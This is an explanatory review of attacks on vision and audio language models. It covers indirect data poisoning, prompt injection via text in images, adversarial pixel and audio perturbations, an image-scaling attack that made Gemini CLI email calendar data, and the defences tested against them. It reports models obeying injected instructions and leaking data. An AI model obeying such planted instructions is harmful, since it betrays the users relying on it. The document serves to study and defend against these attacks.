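Hu, Koyejo and Potts also applied their method to poison made up of existing data. From 740,000 real preference pairs, they selected 25,000 that happened to agree with a hidden instruction, an attack that Aden-Ali's group had already demonstrated. DPO on the selected pairs made five models more sycophantic or, with another selection, more misaligned. The method recovered a revealing prompt for almost all of these models in at least one of three runs. It was less reliable when the researchers had biased the teacher by altering its internal activity, and they haven't tested it on datasets with mixed, real-world contents or on Phantom Transfer.

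### A planted response that never appears in the corpus

Attribution compares gradients to find the training examples responsible for a behaviour. In *Winter Soldier* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues reversed this idea. They chose a secret, consisting of a prompt of random tokens and a short random response, and computed texts whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the secret's. Pretraining on those texts moves a model towards giving the secret response to the secret prompt, although neither appears in its corpus. Bouaziz and colleagues call this indirect data poisoning.

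Poisoned data made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. In one comparison, a model with 360 million parameters trained on 5 billion tokens, of which about 150,000 (0.003%) were poisoned. Scores on standard benchmarks didn't change noticeably.

The purpose was defensive. The owner of a dataset could plant a secret before publishing it and later test whether someone's model had trained on it. The test uses only the model's $\ell$ most likely next tokens, which some commercial services reveal. Because the response is random, a model that never saw the dataset has a chance of $\ell/V$ of ranking each secret token that highly, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. For $n$ secret tokens, the number of hits $T$ then follows

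$$T \sim \text{Binomial}(n,\ \ell/V)$$

An innocent model with a vocabulary of 49,136 has about a 1 in 2,457 chance of including a given secret token in its top 20 predictions. Across four secrets of five tokens each, it would average 0.008 hits. The probability of the largest poisoned model, with 1.4 billion parameters, getting its score by chance was about $10^{-55}$. The best rival method reached about $10^{-15}$ and needed fuller access to the model's probabilities.

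That figure is strong evidence that the model trained on the data, but it is little help in judging how dangerous the attack is. A token counts as a hit if it is among the 20 most likely, so a high score doesn't mean the model would usually write the response. The models were also tiny, and Bouaziz and colleagues left the effects of post-training for future work.

The planted texts are strings of disconnected words, and a public quality classifier rated every one as low quality, so an ordinary pretraining filter would probably remove them. This method hides the behaviour but not the poisoned text, whereas Phantom Transfer hides its poison in readable answers.

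Whoever makes the poison also needs the target model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and must train a similar model to compute the gradients. The two models don't have to be the same size. Poison made with the 1.4-billion-parameter model worked better on a 135-million-parameter model than poison made with a model of that size. A dataset owner who uses poison to protect data must add it before release, so it can't protect data that is already public.

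## Readable text in an image that contradicts the user's request

An attacker who can't access the training data can still put instructions in an image that the finished model reads. Suppose a claims handler at a home insurer uploads a claimant's photograph of a flooded kitchen and asks the assistant to describe it. A card on the fridge door has an instruction to write a poem about the sea instead. The assistant should describe the kitchen and could mention the card, but if the attack succeeds, it writes the poem.

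To respond correctly, the model has to read the card, recognise the words as an instruction and understand that the instruction isn't the handler's. Models now rarely struggle to read the text, but the last step is harder because the photograph arrives as part of the handler's own message. A blanket rule against following text in images wouldn't work, since a pupil who photographs a worksheet and asks for help wants the model to follow the printed instructions. The model has to infer from the typed request whether to follow the instructions in the picture or only report them.

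### How often the words in the picture win

The highest success rates come from tests in which the user asks for nothing. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, put instructions into everyday photographs and sent each one to GPT-4-turbo five times with no typed text. They counted a success when the model produced the attacker's output instead of a description. With brightly coloured lettering, twelve different wordings succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time. When the lettering blended into the background, the best version succeeded 64% of the time. These rates are weak evidence about the claims handler's case, because the model had no user request to override, only its default of describing pictures. Someone who sends only a photograph of an instruction may well want the model to follow it.

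In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, Zhu (2025) showed several models a picture of a tiger with a typed question asking what was in it, while text in the picture told them to reply with a greeting. All of the models could read out the text when asked. The open models with up to 32 billion parameters described the tiger anyway, while the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA, Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4 gave the greeting. In a harder version, where the text told the models to pretend the tiger was a cat, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o complied.

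Zhu concludes that larger models are more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions. If so, the small models failed to carry out the attack rather than resisting it. But the comparison used only one picture, and the models differed in training as well as size. A larger test used only the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA, which picked the right breed for 91.0% of 500 pet photographs. With faint text naming a wrong breed, it gave that breed in up to 76.6% of cases.

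Among newer models, size is a poor guide to vulnerability. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) asked ten models questions about documents that contained an instruction to use an unrelated tool. They supplied each document once as typed text and once as a picture of that text. The table shows how often six of the models called the attacker's tool across 56 test cases.

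| Model | Document as typed text | Document as an image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 55.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 64.3% |

An instruction was never more effective in an image than as text, and it was usually much less effective. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, never obeyed the instruction in the image, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed it more than half the time, so training seems to matter more than model size.

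The team also wrote 21 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as writing about a cat and writing about a dog, and gave six models one instruction from each pair as typed text and the other as an image. Each model answered 420 prompts, with the order and roles swapped to keep the comparison fair. All six models followed the typed instruction more often, from twice as often for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 300 times as often for Kimi-K2.6. A ratio of 300 means that only about one of Kimi-K2.6's 420 answers followed the image. When given only one instruction, the models followed it nearly every time, whether it was typed or in an image, so they could read the images.

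In *MM-IFEval-Pro*, Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026) printed a task in an image, such as classifying a restaurant review, and had the user ask for a transcription of the text. The model passes if the normalised edit distance between its answer and the printed text is below 0.1 (roughly, fewer than one character in ten inserted, deleted or changed). In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, answered "Negative" instead of copying out the review and the instruction. In another, InternVL3.5-8B copied the text and then carried out the printed task, which also counts as a failure.

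The paper reports scores only for the whole benchmark, with and without these items. Adding them lowered InternVL3.5-8B's average from 70.5% to 64.6% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 81.2% to 78.7%, but raised MiniCPM-V 4.5's from 73.4% to 76.8%. If the two averages differ only in whether these items count, MiniCPM's rise is possible only if they make up at least 13% of the test. InternVL's score on them must then lie between about 25% and 65%. Even a score of 65% would mean that the model often failed to copy out plainly printed text when the text described a task.

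The tests with fixed wordings do not measure what a persistent attacker could do. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found in *Repeat-After-Me* that plainly worded instructions in document images made GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro issue one exact tool call in 0% to 18% of cases. Instructions adapted to each model's responses succeeded in 47% to 85% of cases.

### False text about a clear picture

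In the opposite conflict, the picture is genuine and the typed text is wrong. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, tested this with a dataset called ConText-VQA. From 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs, they kept the 920 that all eleven of their models answered correctly. For each question they chose the wrong option that the models had found most plausible, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write messages arguing for it. Each message relied on insistence, a seemingly logical argument, a claim of expertise or an appeal to emotion.

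Average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7% after a single message. The researchers repeated the persuasion for up to four rounds on questions the model still answered correctly, so accuracy could only fall further, but most of the drop came in the first round. The researchers also tested a system prompt that warned the model to check the answer against the image. The table gives the results for the four commercial models.

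| Model | Accuracy after one message | After four rounds | After one message, with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.6% | 79.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 66.5% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.4% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.3% | 12.0% | 22.9% |

The warning improved results by 4 to 9 percentage points, a small gain for the two weakest models. Within each family, larger models did better. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL kept 30.3% of its correct answers after one message, and the 7-billion version kept 64.4%. Larger models were worse at ignoring text in Zhu's test, but both results can hold if larger models are better both at following instructions and at keeping their answers consistent with the image.

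These results probably don't all show text outweighing vision. The false messages came from the user, so a model that gave in may have been deferring to the user. The results for plain insistence suggest this, since an insistent message contains no evidence. Insistence cut GPT-4o's accuracy to 26.4%, whereas the three kinds of message that made an argument left it between 79.6% and 87.4%. Zhang, Ding and colleagues conclude that repetition mainly sways commercial models, but that fits only two of the four. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 59.3% of its answers under insistence and only 10.5% under false logic. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning and required answers in a fixed format, so a model had little chance to point out that the message and the photograph disagreed.

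### How models weigh the two channels

The two kinds of conflict suggest that models tend to follow typed words over words in a picture, and words in a picture over the objects around them. GPT-4 describing a tiger as a cat fits this order, as does ConText-VQA. But studies that vary the quality of each source find that the order can reverse.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four open models a question, a passage that supported one answer and an image that supported another. They blurred the image or replaced words in the passage, in varying amounts, and measured which answer the model found more likely. A simple formula predicted the result:

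$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Here $s$ is the log odds that the model gives the text's answer rather than the image's. The term $e_T$ measures how strongly the passage alone favours the text's answer, $e_V$ measures how strongly the image alone favours it (and is normally negative), and $\pi_0$ is the model's leaning before it gets either. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are fixed for a given model and type of material.

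With the invented values $e_T=4$, $e_V=-3$, $\pi_0=0$, $\beta_T=0.8$ and $\beta_V=1$, the model gives the image more weight than the text. Yet $s = 3.2 - 3 = 0.2$, so it chooses the text's answer 55% of the time because the passage is more explicit. If blur weakens the image's evidence to $e_V=-1$, then $s=2.2$ and the model chooses the text's answer 90% of the time. A model can therefore follow text without being biased towards it, and Barua and colleagues think this explains much of what earlier work called "blind faith in text".

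The formula's weights were fitted on cases where at most one source was damaged, and the formula was then tested on cases where both were. It explained 80% to 86% of the variation for three of the models and 69% for Gemma 3. A rule in which the model follows whichever source it is more confident about explained only 45% to 61%, so the models appear to blend the sources.

The type of material also affects how models respond when one source is hard to read. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) paired a picture of one arithmetic problem with the typed text of another, then made either the picture or the text harder to read. Five of six open models moved away from damaged text more strongly than from a damaged image. When charts and written reports disagreed, all six moved away from a damaged chart more strongly than from a damaged report, as did GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash.

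Some apparent preference for text is a preference for a particular answer. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) describes a test that swaps which source supports which answer. LLaVA-1.6 followed the text in 40.9% of the pairs, but in 40.6% it gave the same answer whichever source supported it. ConText-VQA did not include this swap, and its wrong options were the ones the models already found most plausible.

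*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that models contain information about what an image shows even when their answers follow expectations learned from text, so better image recognition alone is unlikely to prevent wrong answers. All these experiments concern claims, though, and nobody seems to have fitted Barua and colleagues' formula to commands. A command isn't evidence, so it may not combine with the user's request in the same way.

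### Mistakes and attacks

Many conflicts between text and images are accidents. A claimant may type that the flood ruined four chairs when the photograph shows three, or a handler may attach the wrong picture. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers such mistakes, including prompts that give the wrong number of objects, and finds that models stop correcting the number as the objects become more numerous. A fraudulent claimant could type the same false number on purpose, and the model could not tell from that message alone whether the error was deliberate.

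When the typed text and the photograph in an insurance claim disagree, the model should report the mismatch, whether or not the claimant intended it. The insurer can then look into whether it was deliberate. The model should not always trust the photograph, because it may be blurred or the wrong one, and the typed text may be right.

Intent matters even less when the text is an instruction. The card on the fridge might be a joke between flatmates or a trap for the assistant, but either way it doesn't come from the claims handler. Intent matters afterwards, because a joke can be ignored, while a planted instruction suggests that the claimant may have tried other things.

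### Why models obey text they should only report

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues attribute the weaker influence of images to instruction tuning, which rewards models for obeying typed requests and mostly presents images as things to describe. They compared four open models before and after tuning. In Qwen3.5-9B, the success rate of typed injections rose from 2.4% to 69.0%, while the rate for the same injections in images rose only from 0.0% to 4.8%. The pattern was less clear in InternVL3.5-38B, where typed injections succeeded 50.0% of the time before tuning and 57.1% after. A base model may also fail to call a tool simply because it hasn't learned how, so a low rate before tuning isn't good evidence of resistance.

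A second experiment tests the explanation more directly. The team turned harmless instructions into images and trained three open models to follow them. Attacks through images then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often on every model, although the training data contained no attacks. Developers have good reason to train agents that work from screenshots to act on what they see, so the present advantage of typed text over images could shrink.

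The other proposed cause is that the model does not reliably rank the sources in its input. Developers have tried to teach models a ranking, usually one that places the system prompt above the user and the user above tool outputs.

### Training models to rank their sources

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trained models on text alone. Another model rewrote half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model being trained for following the system prompt where the two conflicted and the user everywhere else.

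Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, tested whether this extends to images. They took 7,192 examples of that kind, with rules that a program can check (such as a reply in exactly three paragraphs), and made a second version in which the user's request appeared as a picture of text. They trained two Qwen3-VL models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on the text version, the image version or an even mix of the two. The table shows how often the smaller model then fully complied with harmful requests. Every row except the first includes a system prompt with safety rules.

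| 4-billion model | Harmful request printed in the image | Harmful request split between image and text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.0% | 29.0% |
| Safety prompt only | 13.8% | 27.0% |
| Text-only training | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| Image-only training | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Mixed training | 0.0% | 5.4% |

Text-only training therefore partly carries over to images, and mixed training does best here. The gain is less consistent on a harder test, where the model has to decode mirrored text. The smaller model did worse with text-only training (29.2%) than with the safety prompt alone (21.6%), and the larger model did better with the safety prompt alone (10.6%) than with mixed training (15.3%). These percentages exclude cases where the model couldn't decode the text. For the larger model, that was 23% of cases with the prompt alone and 5% after mixed training, so its two figures cover different sets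 of requests. The model that judged the answers agreed with human raters only 80% of the time.

The training data needed to include conflicts. When Sansoterra and colleagues trained the smaller model only on image requests that agreed with the system prompt, it still complied with 22.6% of the split requests, so practice at reading instructions in images did not teach it when to refuse them.

Their ranking wouldn't resolve the conflict over the fridge card, however, because it treats text in an image as the user's own input and so gives the card the same priority as the claims handler. Half of the training examples also reward the model for following instructions in the image, and Zhang, Baroian and colleagues found that this kind of reward makes models easier to hijack. Training on conflicts with the system prompt may offset that effect, but the tests used harmful requests and didn't include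 cases where a third party's instruction conflicts with a harmless one from the user.

Xiao and colleagues trained models on the missing comparison, ranking the user's typed request above the text in the image. Training on 13,547 examples, a mix of ordinary instructions and printed rival tasks, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's benchmark average from 78.7% to 89.3%. Afterward, both example models copied out the printed tasks they had previously carried out. But the same training without the rival tasks reached 88.4%, so most of the gain in the average came from general practice at following instructions. In every rival-task example, the user asked for a transcription, so a model could succeed by learning to copy text when asked to. That wouldn't help it when a claims handler wants a description of the kitchen.

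## Image changes too small to notice that redirect the model

A claims handler who glances at the photograph will probably notice a card on the fridge door. An attacker can avoid that risk by changing the picture's pixels slightly, so that the handler sees an ordinary kitchen but the vision encoder produces vectors that suit the attacker. These attacks almost always work on a model the attacker can download and study. Against models behind a company's interface, the results vary widely and depend on whether the attacker wants to change how the model describes the image or what it does.

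### The first altered pictures and sounds

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, tried three ways of putting an instruction into a picture or a recording to attack two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. These early models didn't act on instructions added as plain text or speech.

They then tried to alter a picture until its vectors matched those of a written instruction. This also failed, because the image encoder and the text half of the model were trained separately and no picture produced vectors close to those of a sentence, a problem researchers call the modality gap. PandaGPT's encoder also compresses a whole picture into a vector the size of a single token, which leaves little room for a sentence. A perfect match would also have erased the picture's own content, so the model could no longer have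 talked about it.

The third method, which worked, was to search for a change to the picture or sound that made the attacker's text the model's most likely reply, without using the vectors. One altered recording made PandaGPT write a phishing message when the user asked about the sound. In a second version, which the team calls dialog poisoning, the forced reply says that the model will follow some instruction. Chat software feeds earlier replies back to the model at every turn, so this reply becomes part of the model's input, and the model tends to follow the instruction. One picture made LLaVA talk like a pirate, and another made it keep mentioning cows while it still described the picture correctly.

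The user sees the promise in the first reply, so this version is easy to spot. The team also had full access to both models, set no limit on the size of the change and reported examples without success rates.

### A limit on every pixel

Later studies set a limit. Write $M$ for the model, $x_p$ for the user's text and $x_v$ for the image. The text sets an intended task $T$. The attacker wants a different task $T_t$, and can define it with a text and image of their own, $(x_p^t, x_v^t)$, to which the model would answer $y_t$. The attack succeeds if the attacker finds a change $\Delta$ such that

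$$M(x_p,\ x_v+\Delta) = y_t \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert\Delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Under the second condition, no colour value in the picture may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Each pixel has three such values between 0 and 255, and $\varepsilon$ is usually 16 steps, written 16/255, or about 6% of the range.

An attacker can still have a large effect within such a tight limit, because every value can change at once. A picture of 896 by 896 pixels has about 2.4 million values. As a simplification, suppose that raising value $i$ by one unit raises the model's score for the attacker's answer by $w_i$. Moving every value by $\varepsilon$ in its helpful direction then raises the score by $\varepsilon\sum|w_i|$. Random noise of the same strength raises the score about as often as it lowers it, and typically moves it by only $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$. If all $n$ values have equally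 large $w_i$, the chosen change is $\sqrt{n}$ times as effective as noise, or about 1,550 times for this picture.

Researchers usually call changes of this size imperceptible, which slightly overstates the case. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, checked their altered pictures with five similarity formulas and no human viewers. On one formula, where identical pictures score 1, theirs scored 0.71 to 0.73. A rival attack that wrote its instruction in readable letters scored 0.98 or more, because it changed so few pixels. So the formulas don't measure whether a person would notice the changes.

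### Changing the question as well as the picture

Most image-only attacks change how the model interprets the picture, but the model still tries to answer the user's question. If the user asks whether any cutlery is visible and the attack makes the model see a sheep, the model should say there is no cutlery. Yang and colleagues designed their attack, CrossMPI, to change how the model interprets the question too. It alters only the picture, yet the model answers as though the user had asked what animal the picture shows.

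To do this, the search targets the model's internal state as well as its final words. At the layers where text and image come together, it moves that state towards the one that the attacker's own question and picture would produce. The team located those layers by training classifiers to recognise dog breeds from the state at each layer, then changing the question. Rewording it hardly affected the classifiers, but asking about a plane instead of an animal cut their accuracy by about 25% in the middle layers of one model, so the question's meaning seems to start shaping the image information there. The choice of layers mattered little, though. In one comparison the attack succeeded 90.2% of the time with the middle layers, 89.2% with early ones and 87.3% with final ones.

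The tests covered six open models and 500 pictures from each of three collections, with image changes limited to 16/255. When the attacker computed the change on the target model itself, the attack succeeded 99% of the time. The table shows success rates for changes computed on a different model, averaged over the three collections. The rival is the image half of CrossInject, an attack from *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) that also alters text.

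| Target model | CrossMPI | Image half of CrossInject |
|---|---|---|
| BLIVA | 91.2% | 54.5% |
| BLIP-2 | 90.2% | 84.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 89.0% | 41.1% |
| MiniGPT4-vicuna | 70.6% | 24.7% |
| MiniGPT4-llama2 | 36.2% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 20.9% | 24.8% |
| All six | 66.4% | 40.7% |

Yang and colleagues report that CrossMPI beat the average of four rivals by 49 percentage points, but one of those rivals worked 1.6% of the time. The lead over the best rival is 26 points, and on Qwen2.5-VL, the most recent of the six models, CrossMPI did slightly worse.

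The figures also assume that the attacker picked the best model for computing the change. For one collection, pictures computed on MiniGPT4-llama2 fooled BLIP-2 96.1% of the time, compared with 8.8% for those computed on Qwen2-VL. An attacker who doesn't know what the target is built from can't tell which model to use.

The attacker must also know the user's question in advance, which the team lists as a limitation. A claimant can't know what a claims handler will type, but might be able to find out the request if the insurer's software sends the same one with every photograph.

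### Commercial models

Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, attacked four commercial models whose internals they couldn't see. Their method, CoTTA, adds a very faint overlay of the attacker's words to a picture, then alters the pixels further, keeping the total change to each pixel value within 16/255 of the full range. They computed the changes on public vision encoders. In one test, the models described a picture, and the attacker wanted a sentence recommending a web search. In the other, the models answered science questions, and the attacker wanted them to answer "None of the above". Each test used 100 pictures.

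| Model | Description: CoTTA | Description: best rival | Question: CoTTA | Question: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 42% | 82% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 29% | 58% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 69% | 79% | 42% |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 6% | 2% | 0% |

The results on the science questions are more convincing than those on the description test. Ding and colleagues say that the description test requires the exact target sentence, but they counted a success whenever a judge model scored the similarity above 0.3. GPT-4o's average score was 0.34, so many of its successes probably only loosely resembled the target. A model that merely reported the faint words as writing in the picture might also have passed, even though a claims handler would want it to do that. On the science questions, GPT-4o's average score was 0.82 with an 82% success rate, so nearly every success was a full match.

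In a larger run with 1,000 pictures, the description attack succeeded 64.7% of the time on GPT-4o, 54.4% on GPT-5 and 73.2% on Gemini 2.5. The attack still relies partly on written words, though much fainter ones. Without this text overlay, the rate on GPT-4o fell from 74% to 54%.

Getting a model to describe a different scene is easier. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered pictures so that models would describe another picture, again within a limit of 16/255. They counted an attempt as successful if a judge scored the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.5. The attack, called O-Attack, succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, with rates of 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 80.9% on Gemini 3.1 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. Halving the limit to 8/255 cut the average on six of these models from 81.4% to 47.7%.

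More reasoning didn't reliably prevent the attack, which succeeded against GPT-5.5 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high effort. Nie and colleagues also altered violent, sexual and other unsafe pictures and asked models to flag them. The alterations cut GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%.

Claude's low rates in Ding and colleagues' table therefore don't mean that it resists altered images in general. FOA-Attack, an older method used in both studies, made Claude 4.5 output the attacker's sentence in 3% of descriptions, but it changed the scene that Claude 4.6 reported in 50.2% of cases, under a stricter rule for success. The comparison is rough because the model versions differ. For the insurer, a false scene may be the bigger problem. A claimant who can make the assistant describe a dry kitchen as flooded doesn't need it to follow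 instructions, so training it to ignore other people's instructions wouldn't help.

### Why some changes carry over to other models

An attacker who can't see inside the target model computes the image change on another model, called a surrogate, and hopes that it transfers to the target. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) separates pure transfer, which makes no queries to the target, from attacks that use the target's answers to guide the search. Nie and colleagues' results are pure transfer, and even with a single surrogate their attack averaged 60.0% on six commercial models.

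Those results seem to contradict *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). That study covered more than 40 models and looked for single images that would make many of them drop their safety rules. Such images were very hard to find. Jailbreaks partly transferred between models that started from identical parameters and differed only in some additional training, but failed to transfer between models that learned to handle images in one stage of training and models that learned in two.

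The two findings can both be right, because the attacks target different parts of the model. A jailbreak picture has to control the whole reply, which depends on how that particular language model uses the image vectors. A picture that conveys a false scene only has to change the vectors, and separately trained encoders represent pictures in fairly similar ways. Nie and colleagues compared two public encoders with the encoders in two open multimodal models and found strong similarities in the later layers, though the last layer was not the most similar. CrossMPI's tests are consistent with this explanation, since a competing attack that only maximised the attacker's output on the surrogate averaged about 15% on other models.

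Attacks can still be made to transfer better to other models, which would make defense harder. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) attributes the weak transfer of earlier attacks to matching only a summary of the whole image, and reports better results from also matching smaller regions.

### Agents attacked through image and text together

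An attacker who controls more than the picture can combine several weak attacks. CrossInject assumes an attacker who can upload an image, write to the agent and supply a document or web page for it to read. The insurer's claimants can do roughly that, since they send a letter, photographs and paperwork. The attacker puts the instruction in the document, adds a computed string to the written message, and alters the picture, within 16/255, to resemble a generated illustration of the instruction.

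Wang and colleagues tested the attack on two agents, one that writes recipes from photographs of ingredients and one that writes poems about landscapes, each built on two open models. The goal was to make the agents do an unrelated task. When that task was judging the sentiment of a text, the attack succeeded 83% of the time on average, compared with 50% when the document simply contained the instruction. When the task was editing a text, the rates were 41% and 31%.

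Most of that success comes from the text. In the sentiment test with an uploaded document, the full attack averaged 90%, and removing the change to the picture lowered this to 72%. Replacing that change with random noise gave 71%, as expected if noise largely cancels itself out. An older attack that altered only the picture scored 0% in every setting. The image half of CrossInject reached 40.7% in Yang and colleagues' tests, but there the target answer was an animal or a telephone. A picture can easily be made to resemble a sheep, but it is less clear how to make one resemble a request for sentiment analysis.

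The team also tested a model as the driving assistant of a small robot car. They told it to speed through a stop sign, against its standing instructions. The model followed the command in 4 of 10 runs, and in 9 of 10 when the researchers added the computed string and put an altered patch on the sign. Ten runs are too few to estimate the size of the effect. The patch was also a physical object, not a faint change to a photograph.

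### Compression, resizing and other defences

Changes this small are fragile. Yang and colleagues ran CrossMPI's images through five defences, and the table averages their results over five open models and three collections. They used MiniGPT4-llama2, one of the five models tested, to generate all the changes.

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 85.9% |
| Answers from cropped copies, used to correct the main answer | 31.2% |
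| Random resizing and padding | 24.0% |
| Random rotation of up to 15 degrees | 23.7% |
| JPEG compression | 15.1% |
| Majority vote over five copies, each with 20% of pixels hidden | 2.9% |

Resizing and rotation each removed more than two thirds of the attack's success, although the team describes them as limited protection. They did so even though the search for the image change had included scaling and rotation so that the change would survive them. The search hadn't included JPEG compression, so an attacker who expected compression might do better than 15%. The majority vote is the most effective defence but needs the most computation, because the model has to answer five times. The paper doesn't report how any of these defences affects accuracy on ordinary pictures, and hiding a fifth of the pixels could well matter for an assistant that has to read small print on a repair bill. Resizing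 can also help an attacker, who can build a picture that reveals its instruction only once the software shrinks it.

Blurring the picture lowered CrossInject's success rate by only 2.8 points on average. The picture contributed about 18 points to that rate, which limited how much blurring could help. Putting a reminder of the agent's real job in the document lowered the success rate by 6.7 points.

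### Altered sound

Attackers can make similar changes to the sound in meeting recordings, voice messages and online videos. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AudioHijack, which alters 15-second clips so that the change sounds like the natural echo of a room. Unlike CrossMPI, AudioHijack doesn't require knowing what the user will ask. The researchers computed each change over 100 user requests and tested it on 100 others. Across 13 open models and six kinds of misbehaviour, from refusing requests to misusing tools, average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%.

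Audio changes computed on open models from Microsoft and Mistral also made those companies' voice services misuse tools, with success rates of 58% and 65%. These rates may overstate how well the attack transfers, because the services run versions of the same open models and the tests used only clips that had already worked locally. On a larger Mistral model, which shares the audio encoder but has a different language model, the success rate was 41% for tool misuse and 14% for planting a phishing link.

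Simple defences did worse here than with pictures. Filtering and resampling the sound barely helped separate altered clips from clean ones. Asking the model to check its own answer caught 28% of attacks. A detector based on how the model divides its attention between the recording and the user's request caught 93%, and 98% of the clips it flagged had been altered. When the attacker knew about the detector and weakened the attack slightly, the detector caught 69%.

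An attacker in the same room can also use sound. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) describes commands carried on ultrasound, which people can't hear but a microphone picks up, and audible speech too distorted for people to understand but not for the model to process.

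## Hidden image instructions in deployed products

Shrinking an image destroys many of the faint pixel changes that redirect a model, but it can also make a hidden instruction readable. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, the security firm Trail of Bits (2025) made images that looked harmless at full size but showed an instruction once a product shrank them for its model. The firm tested this on products already in use, so the result depended on the surrounding software as well as the model.

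### A picture that changes as it shrinks

The main demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, connected to Zapier, a service that lets one program take actions in others. The user gave the assistant an ordinary-looking picture. The command line shows no preview, so the user never saw the smaller version that reached the model. The instruction in that version made the assistant take data from the user's Google Calendar and email it to the attacker without asking the user to confirm.

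Trail of Bits' pictures also worked on Gemini's website, Google's Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's API, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark, an AI product from another company. Vertex AI Studio displays the full-size picture while the model receives the small one, so even a careful user would check the wrong image. The firm published videos and screenshots but no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

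The attack works because shrinking throws information away, and the attacker can predict which information will remain. Software computes each pixel $s$ of the small picture from nearby pixels $p_i$ of the large one:

$$s = \sum_i w_i\, p_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

If a product shrinks a photograph from 3,584 by 3,584 pixels to 896 by 896, each pixel in the smaller image replaces a block of 16. The crudest method copies one pixel from the block and ignores the other 15. If an attacker brightens that pixel by 160 steps on a scale of 255, the model's copy is 160 steps brighter at that point. A person looking at the large photograph can't make out single pixels and sees roughly the block's average, which has risen by only 10 steps.

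Better methods blend several pixels, but they often weight some far more than others, so an attacker can still exploit the same weakness to a lesser extent. Trail of Bits compares this to sampling a patterned ribbon at intervals as it moves past. If the pattern changes faster than the samples are taken, the reconstructed pattern can look completely different from the real one.

This attack doesn't require access to the model's parameters, as optimised pixel changes usually do, because the model receives plain writing. But the attacker needs to know how the product shrinks pictures, and software libraries do it in slightly different ways. Trail of Bits had to work out each product's method by sending it test images. That is a modest obstacle, since once an attacker knows the method, the attack would work against everyone who uses the same version of the product.

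### Who left the door open

Trail of Bits doesn't report any response from Google or Genspark, or whether either company changed its product. The calendar theft also depended on a setting outside the model. Trail of Bits used Zapier's default configuration, which tells Gemini CLI to trust Zapier's tools and skip confirmations. With Google's defaults, Gemini CLI would have asked the user for approval, according to its manual, so Google and Zapier could each fairly blame the other.

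Trail of Bits recommends that products limit the size of uploaded pictures instead of shrinking them. If shrinking is unavoidable, the product should show the user the exact image the model will receive, even in command-line and programming tools. A size limit is more dependable because a preview only helps if someone looks at it, and nobody will look when, for example, a home insurer's software sends thousands of claimants' photographs to a model overnight.

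Trail of Bits also advises against searching for the safest method of shrinking images, because the attack isn't limited to the common methods. A talk under the same title at Black Hat Europe (2025) extended the idea to other processing that happens before the model gets its input, including changes to audio. The firm considers the strongest defence to be requiring the user's explicit approval before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

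Coding assistants were still vulnerable to malicious images in July 2026, when *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood, 2026) reported new research in which a harmless-looking image file could fool the assistants into exposing sensitive data.

### Faint text in browser screenshots

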